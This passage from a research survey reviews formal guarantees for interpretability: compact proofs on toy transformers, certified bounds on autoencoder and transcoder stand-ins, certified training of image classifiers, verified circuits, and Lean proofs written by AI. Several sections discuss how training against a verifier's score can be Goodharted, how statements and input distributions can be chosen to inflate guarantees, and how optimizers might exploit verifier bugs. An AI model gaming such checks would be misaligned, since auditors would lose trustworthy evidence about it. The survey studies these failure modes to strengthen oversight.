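A second proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Mixing two smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two could alone, provided the proof allows for the worst possible order. To show that the model gets 12, 50, 30, 7 right, the proof only needs to check simpler sequences in which 50 is the largest number, 7 comes last and the other places hold copies of 50 and at most one other number from the sequence. This leaves fewer than 200,000 cases in total. Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic because the computation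 it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per place, here 64.

The sub-cubic proofs also use knowledge of the two circuits. Attention depends mainly on a number's size and very little on which number comes last, so the proofs can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the most harmful output from that group. If another number is too close to the largest, the proofs count the sequence as an error.

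| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct path approximated | about 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on attention errors | about 2 million | 28.3% |

These are averages over the 151 models, with compute rounded to a power of two. The direct path is the route from the last number to the answer that bypasses attention.

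The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the sequence. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would require running about 10³⁶ sequences. The cubic proof still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and took under two minutes. Gross and colleagues tested 604 further models on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the same proof strategies worked for all three lengths.

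### Shorter proofs and understanding

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. They measured how much of the model each strategy explains by counting the dimensions it leaves unexplained. For example, if a proof treats part of the model as a black box that turns each of 64 numbers into two outputs, someone has to run that part to find the 128 output values, so it adds 128 unexplained dimensions. Brute force leaves about a billion unexplained dimensions, the cubic proof about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proofs between 4,000 and 8,000.

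Shorter proofs were therefore associated with more understanding. Part of this link holds by construction, because most of a proof's computation goes into filling in the values it does not explain. Comparing models at a fixed proof length is more informative. The sub-cubic proofs approximate the attention circuit by a single pattern, "larger numbers get more weight", and models in which this pattern was more dominant tended to get tighter bounds. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

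Across all the strategies, more understanding went with looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend found within each one. A shorter proof has to leave more out, and each omission lowers the accuracy it can guarantee in the worst case. Good understanding recovers some of that loss, but it never recovered all of it in these models.

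Some of the tightness comes from how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose one part of a model raises the right answer's lead by 10 on certain inputs and by 0 on the rest, while another part lowers it by 10 on the same inputs. The two effects cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately will still subtract 10. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average effect of one part into the other before they take worst cases. Without that step, the sub-cubic bound would be 34.9% instead of 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

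### Errors without structure

The main obstacle to short proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A mechanistic explanation describes the large patterns in the weights and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. This noise does little harm in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst way the noise in one component could combine with the noise in the next.

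Suppose we multiply four 100-by-100 matrices whose entries are each 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs. Each entry in the product of the first two is a sum of 100 terms, each 0.01 or −0.01. Because the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and a typical entry is about 0.1 in size. It stays about that size after we multiply by the third and fourth matrices. Someone who knows only the size of the original values, and not their signs, can't assume that any terms cancel.

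| Tables multiplied | Typical entry | Largest entry that the proof must allow for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 |

Multiplying the tables out would settle the matter, but the shortest proofs are short because they avoid that computation.

The attention circuit in the number-finding models is a product of four such matrices. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the leftover error could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. A bound that multiplied out some of the matrices gave 5.7, and the bound that needed the least computation gave 97. Another standard method gave 2,732. Switching from the kind of bound that multiplied out some of the matrices to the kind that needed the least computation accounts for the fall from 61% to 28% in the last two rows of the accuracy table. This network has only one layer.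 Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the project, lists error growth that is exponential in the number of layers among the open problems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work, concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. It argues that a lack of structure is very hard to prove, even in cases like the digits of π, which look random. ARC prefers estimates that assume there is no further structure until someone finds it, but these estimates come with no guarantee. Stronger automated provers could find short proofs where they exist. They would not help if there is no short reason why the errors don't accumulate, which Gross and colleagues suspect is common.

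### Two accounts of the same network

If a proof score is a good test of explanations, it should distinguish a complete explanation from an incomplete one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) provides a suitable case for checking this. Two earlier teams, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, had studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of the same items, and reached different conclusions about how the networks do it.

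There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, so the network has 14,400 pairs to combine. According to Stander and colleagues, each neuron responds the same way to every rearrangement in a family, such as all those that move the first item to third place. Wu and colleagues found this true but incomplete. In their account, the neurons correspond to pairs of points in a symmetric figure, and each rearrangement of the items also rearranges the points. If a network worked exactly like this, it would treat all 14,400 pairs alike, so one pair would be enough to test it.

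They turned each account into a bound in the same four steps:

1. Use the account to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower bound on the idealized network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealized ones, in a way that could reduce this lead.
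4. Count the pair as correct only if the margin is larger than the difference.

Suppose the idealized network gives the right answer a lead of 5, and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3. The right answer must still win by at least 2. If the account is badly wrong, the idealized network may still have a lead of 5, but the real network might reduce it by as much as 12, so the pair no longer counts. Inventing an account with a lead of 1,000 wouldn't help, because the third step compares the account with the real weights, and the possible reduction would grow along with the lead.

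Wu and colleagues formally require the procedure to output a valid lower bound whatever account it receives, so a false account can't produce a false bound. An account that simply stated the network's accuracy would not improve the bound, because the procedure does not assume that any part of the account is true.

On 100 trained networks, the account based on families of rearrangements always gave an accuracy bound of 0%. The account based on symmetric figures gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks and close to 0% for most of the others. Computing this bound took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for running the network on every pair. Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found places where their understanding was incomplete. Many of these networks departed from the account, for example because some of the required pairs of points were missing.

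A more common way to test an explanation is to alter parts of the network and see whether its performance changes as the explanation predicts. Stander and colleagues did this, and their results agreed with their account. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not have worked that way, and the results still favored the account. In this case, at least, the proof was a stricter test than the experiment.

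But a bound of 0% is weak evidence against an account. Stander and colleagues had identified a real property of the neurons, but their description left many weights undetermined, so the procedure used the worst case for all of them. Wu and colleagues also concede that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Nobody has a formal rule for turning a verbal explanation into a procedure, so a low bound can result from a poor explanation or a poor translation.

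### Addition as an area under a curve

The number-finding models have no MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that make up much of a normal language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to an MLP layer. The network in that paper adds two numbers and wraps around at 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of its 512 neurons, but had checked the step in between only by running every input.

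Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the exact integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

taken over a full circle, where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, with a width and height set by its weights.

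The widths of the rectangles are enough to bound the error of such an approximation, without running the network on any inputs. For the four frequencies in the main model, Yip and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 48% to 70% of the integral's size. The actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds are more than ten times too large because they don't account for how rectangles that are too wide in one place partly make up for gaps elsewhere. Yip and colleagues knew no efficient way to compute this effect. Most of the 150 other networks they trained showed the same pattern.

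These figures bound the error of one component and do not guarantee that the network adds correctly. They still count as compression, because any error bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the neurons that holds for every input.

### Language models

Gross and colleagues had to write a new proof by hand for their task, an approach that would be infeasible for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general method that starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a model with one shared list of features. Once someone proves that the method is sound, it applies to any model with a crosscoder.

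The proof goes through the model one layer at a time. If ε is the largest possible error after the previous layer, K is the most that the next layer can magnify a difference, and δ is the new error that the features introduce, then the error after that layer is at most

K · ε + δ

With K = 3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two and 328 after eight. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports the same difficulty in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The recipe gave useful bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

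That is the largest model for which any of these papers describes a specific useful bound. The paper also measured how crosscoders behave on larger models but proved nothing about those models as a whole. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four approaches to explaining networks and calls compact proofs promising because the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together. Jaburi also co-wrote the group-operations paper, so this endorsement is not independent. *Evaluating Explanations* too describes scaling to much larger models as an open problem.

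The crosscoder experiments also come closest to testing what happens when someone trains on a proof's score. The proof handles only the strongest feature at each neuron exactly, so part of δ comes from other features that affect the same neuron at the same time. The researchers added a penalty for these other features to the crosscoder's training and left the language model unchanged. With a moderate penalty, the strongest feature at each neuron alone preserved 63% as much of the layer's function as the full crosscoder did, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

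With a stronger penalty, the strongest feature's share of the activity at each neuron rose to 80%, from 30% without a penalty, but the full crosscoder preserved only half as much of the layer's function as before. The explanation had become easier to prove things about but less accurate. This is a mild form of Goodharting, which was possible because the penalty covered only one part of the bound. A complete bound also includes the error between the crosscoder's output and the right answer, so it would have reflected at least some of the lost accuracy.

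### Training against a proof

Training can make a probe's measured accuracy out of date, but the theorem behind a compact proof covers every model of the same architecture, including any that training could produce. If developers trained a model to raise C(M), the proof's lower bound on accuracy, the trained model's accuracy would still be at least C(M), and they would not need a held-out check to establish this.

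Choosing the highest of several sound lower bounds is safe because all of them are true, whereas choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky errors. If three sound procedures give lower bounds of 40%, 60% and 70% for the same model, its accuracy is at least 70%, however many procedures someone tried before finding that bound. Gross and colleagues select in this way on a small scale when they report the best of their sub-cubic bounds for each model.

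This argument rests on the theorem, and the experiments have hardly tested it. Wu and colleagues compared explanations that people had proposed in good faith. None of the papers trained a model or an explainer for thousands of steps to raise a complete bound, as other researchers have done with probes and reward models.

Such a test could expose faults in the software, which the theorem does not cover. Gross and colleagues prove their theorems for exact real numbers and leave computers' rounding errors for later work. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) warns that programs that verify neural networks can also contain bugs that break soundness. Having a small independent program check a recorded proof can reduce this risk, though the records tend to be extremely large. A rare bug may never matter when researchers write proofs honestly, but an optimizer that gains from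 a wrong bound might find it.

The easiest part of a proof to game is the statement it proves. Suppose a model finds the largest of four numbers correctly except when the last number is 63, which happens in one random sequence out of 64. A guarantee of 98% accuracy on random sequences would be true but worthless to someone whose sequences all end in 63. Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs bound each group of inputs separately, so anyone can recalculate the guarantee for other distributions. But someone has to think of the right distribution, and a developer who wants a high score can choose one on which the model does well.

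Choosing the property to prove is harder still for a language model. No one can yet write "answers honestly" as a formula that a procedure could evaluate, as they can for "outputs the largest number". A developer could produce a valid proof of a precise property that is only loosely related to honesty.

A valid proof can also explain very little. Brute force is the extreme case and is easy to recognize because the proof is so long, but other cases are harder to spot. The step that raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% left the number of unexplained dimensions about the same. It relied on knowing that some parts of the model hardly vary, but most of the gain came from a better inequality. A difference between two explanations' bounds therefore partly reflects the mathematical skill that went into the proofs.

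An account can also contain false details that do not affect the bound. In the example with a lead of 5 and a difference of 3, another mistake in the account could raise the difference to 4, and the pair would still count as correct. Commentary that the procedure does not use, such as a story about why the network learned its method, does not affect the bound. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence for an account's main structure but poor evidence for its individual claims.

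Developers could also train models to be easier to prove things about. The Topos Institute slides give "If we can measure it, we can optimize for it" as a reason to want such a metric, and they list fine-tuning as a possible way to deal with noise. Suppose a model has 99.9% accuracy and a proven minimum of 70%, and fine-tuning changes these to 97% and 95%. The model is now slightly less accurate, but its users have a much stronger guarantee. Many people would accept that trade, which resembles the legibility tax in prover-verifier games.

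The risk is in behaviour that the theorem doesn't cover. Training would simplify whatever affects the bound but wouldn't push the rest to become simpler, so a model could become easy to analyse on the chosen inputs and stay as opaque as before on all others. The guarantee would still be true, but it would be wrong to apply it to the whole model.

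## Certificates that an interpretable stand-in matches the model

The work on compact proofs left open what happens when someone trains on a formal bound. Ladner and Althoff (2026) come closest to testing this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took the readable stand-ins that researchers use to interpret language models, computed a guaranteed bound on how far a stand-in's output can be from the model's, and trained stand-ins to lower that bound. The bound fell by about 90%, but hardly any of the features an auditor would read were provably stable.

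### Replacement networks

A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a stand-in, a sparse, readable network that imitates part of the model, and use it to explain the model. Ladner and Althoff study two kinds of stand-in. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activations, while transcoders predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains transcoders with the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity as sparse autoencoders, but measures the error against the MLP layer's output. For OpenAI's GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers, both kinds of stand-in have 24,576 features. A language model labels the features, and an auditor reads the labels of the active ones.

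Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces all the model's MLP layers with a transcoder and traces how the features affect one another. The transcoder makes errors, but researchers can measure them on a given prompt and add them back. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the result as a local replacement model. It matches the original model on that prompt by construction, but researchers have to measure the errors again for any other prompt.

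### How paraphrases change the features

An auditor would hope to see roughly the same features when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this on Wikipedia sentences. In each, they chose a word with several senses and changed only the words before it, since later words can't affect the model's activations at that point. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word, and for a major one, a language model rewords the text.

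They used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 strongest features before and after. The index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows averages over each model's layers.

| Model | Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
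| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

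The drops that the paper emphasises, 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, both come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder. Most of the other stand-ins kept about 14 to 18 of their top 20 features after a minor paraphrase.

Even these overlaps may be lower than those real sentences would produce. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the paraphrases produced, drew a box around them and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. The paper's opening example, in which a synonym seems to change the reading of "culture" from biology to the workplace, comes from such a search rather than from the activations of the paraphrased sentence.

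High overlap would not be enough either. Ladner and Althoff imagine a stand-in with built-in biases so large that the same harmless features are active for every input. Its overlap is always a perfect 1, whatever the model does. A stability score is therefore useful only if the stand-in also follows the model.

### Delta-equivalence

To check that, Ladner and Althoff define a property they call δ-equivalence. Let S be a set of possible activations at one layer. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to the MLP layer on S if, for every H in S and every position i in the output,

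|MLP(H)ᵢ − TC(H)ᵢ| ≤ δ

where MLP(H) is the layer's output and TC(H) is the transcoder's prediction of it. For an autoencoder, the comparison is between H and its reconstruction. If a layer outputs (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the transcoder (1.8, −0.7, 0.5), the largest difference is 0.3, so δ must be at least 0.3. The stand-in counts as faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but the definition sets no threshold.

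The stand-in that always shows the same features could pass this test on one small box, because a constant output can be close to every point in it. It would fail on other sentences, where the activations are different, so the test has to cover many boxes as well as every point in each.

Each box contains infinitely many points, so the verifier has to calculate with ranges. Calculating separate ranges for the model and the stand-in and then subtracting them gives a poor estimate of their difference. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, so subtracting them gives −4.1 to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The estimate is too wide because the subtraction ignores the fact that both functions receive the same x. Paulsen and colleagues found that two leading verifiers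 of the time could not even prove that a network agrees with an identical copy.

Ladner and Althoff reduce this loss by enclosing each bend in a network between two parallel lines. Each network then becomes a matrix M plus a range of leftover error, and the verifier can subtract the matrices before it considers the worst case:

difference = (M_model − M_stand-in) · H + leftover errors

Suppose the model computes max(0, 2.1x) and the stand-in computes max(0, 2x), again for x between −1 and 1. The model's output lies between 1.05x and 1.05x + 1.05, and the stand-in's between x and x + 1. Their difference is then between 0.05x − 1 and 0.05x + 1.05, which keeps it within −1.05 to 1.10. Bounding the two outputs separately would give −2 to 2.1, and the true range is 0 to 0.1. Smaller input boxes allow much tighter bounds. For example, if x stays between 0.5 and 1, neither function bends, and the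 method gives the exact range, 0.05 to 0.1.

The verifier finds the smallest δ it can prove by starting from a guess, lowering it after each successful proof and raising it after each failure. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. A separate search looks for points where the model and the stand-in differ a lot. The true δ lies between the largest difference found and the smallest δ proved.

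For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proven limit was below 1, roughly as much as the altered inputs shifted the model's own activations. In later layers the proven limit rose, but so did the largest difference found, so overly conservative bounds from the verifier can't fully explain the rise. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation rather than copy their input.

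### Training on the verifier's bound

Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned the layer-6 autoencoder on 600 sentences and tested it on 200 others. Ordinary reconstruction error made up 90% of the loss, and the size of the set of possible errors, which the verifier computes, made up the other 10%. The fine-tuning changed only the autoencoder, not GPT-2.

The median proven limit on the test sentences fell to about 50, implying an earlier median of about 500. Like the bounds from compact proofs, these limits remain valid after training. But 50 is not obviously small. In a typical test sentence, every activation value was within 0.69 of the centre of its box. For a quarter of the sentences, the limit was still above 870.

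A further test shows where the improvement came from by comparing training on the verifier's set with training on difficult points found by search. The test used boxes in which all 768 numbers could vary by the same amount.

| Allowed change | Original | Trained on difficult points | Trained on the verifier's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |
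| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

These are median proven limits. In the smallest box, training made the limit almost three times worse. Such a box is close to a single point, so its limit should be close to the ordinary reconstruction error. The trained autoencoder therefore probably copies unaltered sentences less accurately than the original. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge a slight loss of this kind. The larger boxes were the only ones where training on the verifier's set was clearly better than training on difficult points.

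Accuracy fell much more when the training used LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that restricts changes to the weights. Loosening this restriction by one step lowered the median proven limit from 136 to 61 but raised the reconstruction error on unaltered sentences from 123 to 766, compared with 16 for unrestricted training. A developer who chose between the two restricted versions by their median limit would pick the one that copies activations far less accurately on average. This can happen even if every certificate is correct, because the median limit describes the largest error on a typical sentence, while the reconstruction error is an average that a few bad sentences can dominate.

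Training also cut the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9, although nothing in the loss directly rewarded sparsity. The number probably fell because every feature that might be active enlarges the set of possible errors, and switching features off shrinks it. Ladner and Althoff consider fewer features easier to interpret, but warn that a stand-in with too few may lack a feature for some unsafe concept, which would then go unobserved. Fine-tuning can also change what a feature responds to, so the old labels may no longer fit the features that remain.

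### Two or three features out of twenty

After this training, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of a sentence's top 20 features would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The body of the paper acknowledges that this is not a substantial improvement on the original autoencoder. The experiments therefore don't support the abstract's claim that the training restores "a feature-level interpretation that safety auditors can act on".

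For this guarantee, the verifier computes the lowest and highest strength that each feature can reach in the box. A feature is sure to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. For example, if a feature's strength varies between 3 and 5 and 19 others can reach 3, it is sure to stay, but if 25 others can, the verifier can't guarantee that it will. The test is cautious because those 25 might never all reach 3 on the same input. After training, about 14 features were active for an average unaltered sentence, but about 5,600 could become active somewhere in its box. The top 20 must often have included inactive features, because fewer than 20 were usually active.

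The results for Llama 3.2 1B show even more clearly that a small δ reveals little about the features. The model's autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of 131,072 features. At layer 1, the verifier proved a median limit of 1.9 on the error for major paraphrases, but it could not determine whether an auditor would see 131,037 of the features as on or off.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of stable features to the language model. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should show different features when the model computes something different. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because the prediction stayed the same for the other 79%. A synonym can also change the next word for good reasons. A more direct test would compare the features' stability on sentences where the prediction changed with their stability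 on sentences where it did not.

Some evidence also suggests that stand-ins can be more fragile than the model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to an input can alter an autoencoder's features without notably affecting the model's activations.

### Boxes built one layer at a time

A certificate for layer 6 covers every point in that layer's box, but the researchers built the box from the paraphrases they ran. Another paraphrase could produce activations outside the box, where the certificate would not apply. To cover every combination of synonyms, they would have to start with all the combinations at the input and compute a set at each layer that must contain every resulting activation. Ladner and Althoff report that these sets often grow too large to be useful.

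They propose another way to connect the layers, in which the verifier would check that every possible output of each block falls inside the next block's box. If this held for every block, the separate certificates would combine into one for the whole model. At layer 6, the current boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging them would probably raise the limits a lot. In the test with equal changes to every number, a box five times wider (0.5 instead of 0.1) raised the trained autoencoder's limit by a factor of about 190.

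They also suggest retraining parts of the language model so that its activations vary less, which would put optimization pressure on the model as well as on its explanation.

Even a certificate for the whole model would have a gap. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) both conclude that guarantees proved for exact arithmetic can fail when a computer runs the network.

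### Certified training of image classifiers

Researchers have been training image classifiers on certified bounds for much longer. They want the classifier to give the right answer even if every pixel value changes slightly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer under all changes up to a given size.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates the method's weakness with a network that adds the outputs of two neurons, x and −x, so the sum is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, the neurons' ranges are 0 to 1 and −1 to 0, so the method gives the sum a range of −1 to 1.

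Suppose the two neurons instead output 3x and −2x. Their sum is x, which lies between 0 and 1, but the interval bound is −2 to 3. Training with a penalty on the width of the bound favours outputs of x and 0, which have the same sum and an exact bound. The network becomes easier to certify because it stops relying on large values that cancel, but it also becomes less accurate if it needs such cancellation to classify images well.

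In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma measured this drawback by comparing adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from images altered to cause mistakes, with classifiers of the same design that also trained on interval bounds.

| Images and largest change | Training | Correct | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
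| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | With interval bounds | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | With interval bounds | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | With interval bounds | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

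The zeros are estimates, since the verifier could not verify any of the first ten images within its time limit. The adversarially trained classifiers may well be robust on many images, but nobody could prove it. Interval training made proofs possible for nearly every image that survived the attacks, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points for the larger changes to CIFAR-10 images.

The best methods now train on a mixture of the interval bound, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and the loss on altered images, which can underestimate it because a search can miss the worst case. The mixture is not itself a valid bound, but the final certificate is still trustworthy because a sound verifier checks the finished classifier. When Melis and colleagues gave the interval bound less weight, certified accuracy rose at first and collapsed only when the weight became very small.

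Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same classifier of handwritten digits with several kinds of bound. Intervals, the loosest, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while two much tighter kinds, CROWN and DeepZ, gave about 70%. If training always found the best possible weights, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse, so the problem must lie in how gradient descent responds to the bounds.

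Consider a neuron that computes max(0, x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. For any w between −1 and 1, the neuron's lowest value is 0. CROWN bounds the neuron from below with a straight line, which it chooses according to w. When w is 0 or less, it uses the constant line at 0, which gives the correct minimum. When w is above 0, it uses x + w, whose lowest value is w − 1. As w rises past 0, the bound jumps from 0 to −1, and the gradient on either side doesn't reflect this jump. Interval bounds give 0 for every w in this range. DeepZ has no such jumps, but its bounds can vary in a very complicated way as the weights change, so gradient descent can get stuck. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified bounds, and none of them did better than intervals.

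Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that interval methods still give the best results. They tuned competing methods equally carefully and found that recent progress had been smaller than the original papers suggested. Proving the results has also become a bottleneck. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of 60 problems from classifiers trained for certification, some of which a leading verifier had failed to solve despite substantial computation.

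This record suggests that Ladner and Althoff could improve their certificates without tightening the training bound. They already use plain intervals for the accumulated approximation errors during training. The record also suggests that the loss of reconstruction accuracy they observed is normal for certified training and not specific to their autoencoder.

### Matching outputs by a different mechanism

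A stand-in with a δ of 0 could still misrepresent how the model works, because δ-equivalence compares only outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings are known. A transcoder that spans several layers can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gives the same outputs but leaves the intermediate steps out of the explanation. The accompanying post attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which rewards the transcoder for leaving out features in the middle layers. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes another case. When one input recurs often in the training data, a transcoder can learn a feature that recognises it and produces the memorised output, even if the model computes the answer in the usual way.

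Researchers can explain a model with its own parts instead of training a separate stand-in. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that produces a behaviour when the rest are held at fixed values. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs for every input in a region. They start with the full network and remove one component at a time, but only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches the full network.

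| Images | Components, sampled circuit | Components, proved circuit | Sampled circuits that matched throughout | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Every proved circuit matched the model throughout its region, because the procedure accepts only circuits that do. The proved circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. However, sampling took less than a second, and Hadad and colleagues tested only small image networks.

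The proved circuits are also guaranteed to match the model when the values of the components outside the circuit vary within the range that real inputs could produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by fixing those components at zero or at their average still matched under this variation, compared with all of the proved ones.

A proof of a match doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation, or the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, a and b, that are each 0 or 1. Six components compute b, a, a, a XOR b, a XOR b and 0, where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with XOR, so the duplicates cancel and the output is always b. The first component alone reproduces this output, but so does a circuit of one component that computes a and one that computes a XOR b. Removing either component from that pair breaks the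 match, so a procedure that deletes components one at a time could stop there. An auditor who received only that circuit would have a correct proof but would wrongly conclude that the network needs a to compute b.

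## Machine-checked mathematics written by AI

The certificates described so far cover small networks or single layers. Formal checkers have faced their heaviest optimization pressure so far in mathematics, where developers train theorem-proving models with a proof checker's verdict as the reward. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs for some of the best-known open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. This work does not test interpretability, because a theorem about prime numbers does not explain the network that proved it.

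### What Lean checks

Most of these proofs are in Lean, the language suggested earlier for the mathematical parts of debates. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes Lean's two layers. A large outer layer translates what a person or an AI writes, including shortcuts and automated steps, into a minimal formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translated proof step by step.

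Someone who relies on the kernel's verdict still has to trust four things:

1. The kernel, which is software and can have bugs.
2. The axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation, reviewing a Lean project about software, points out that a single inconsistent axiom makes every statement provable.
3. The definitions. A theorem about groups is a theorem about whatever the code defines as a group.
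4. The match between the formal statement and the one that people care about.

The work of checking the definitions varies greatly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives two examples in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have checked. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what that theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

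Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But a proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier, such as a definition that accidentally excludes the difficult cases.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Buzzard's post includes a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

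for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

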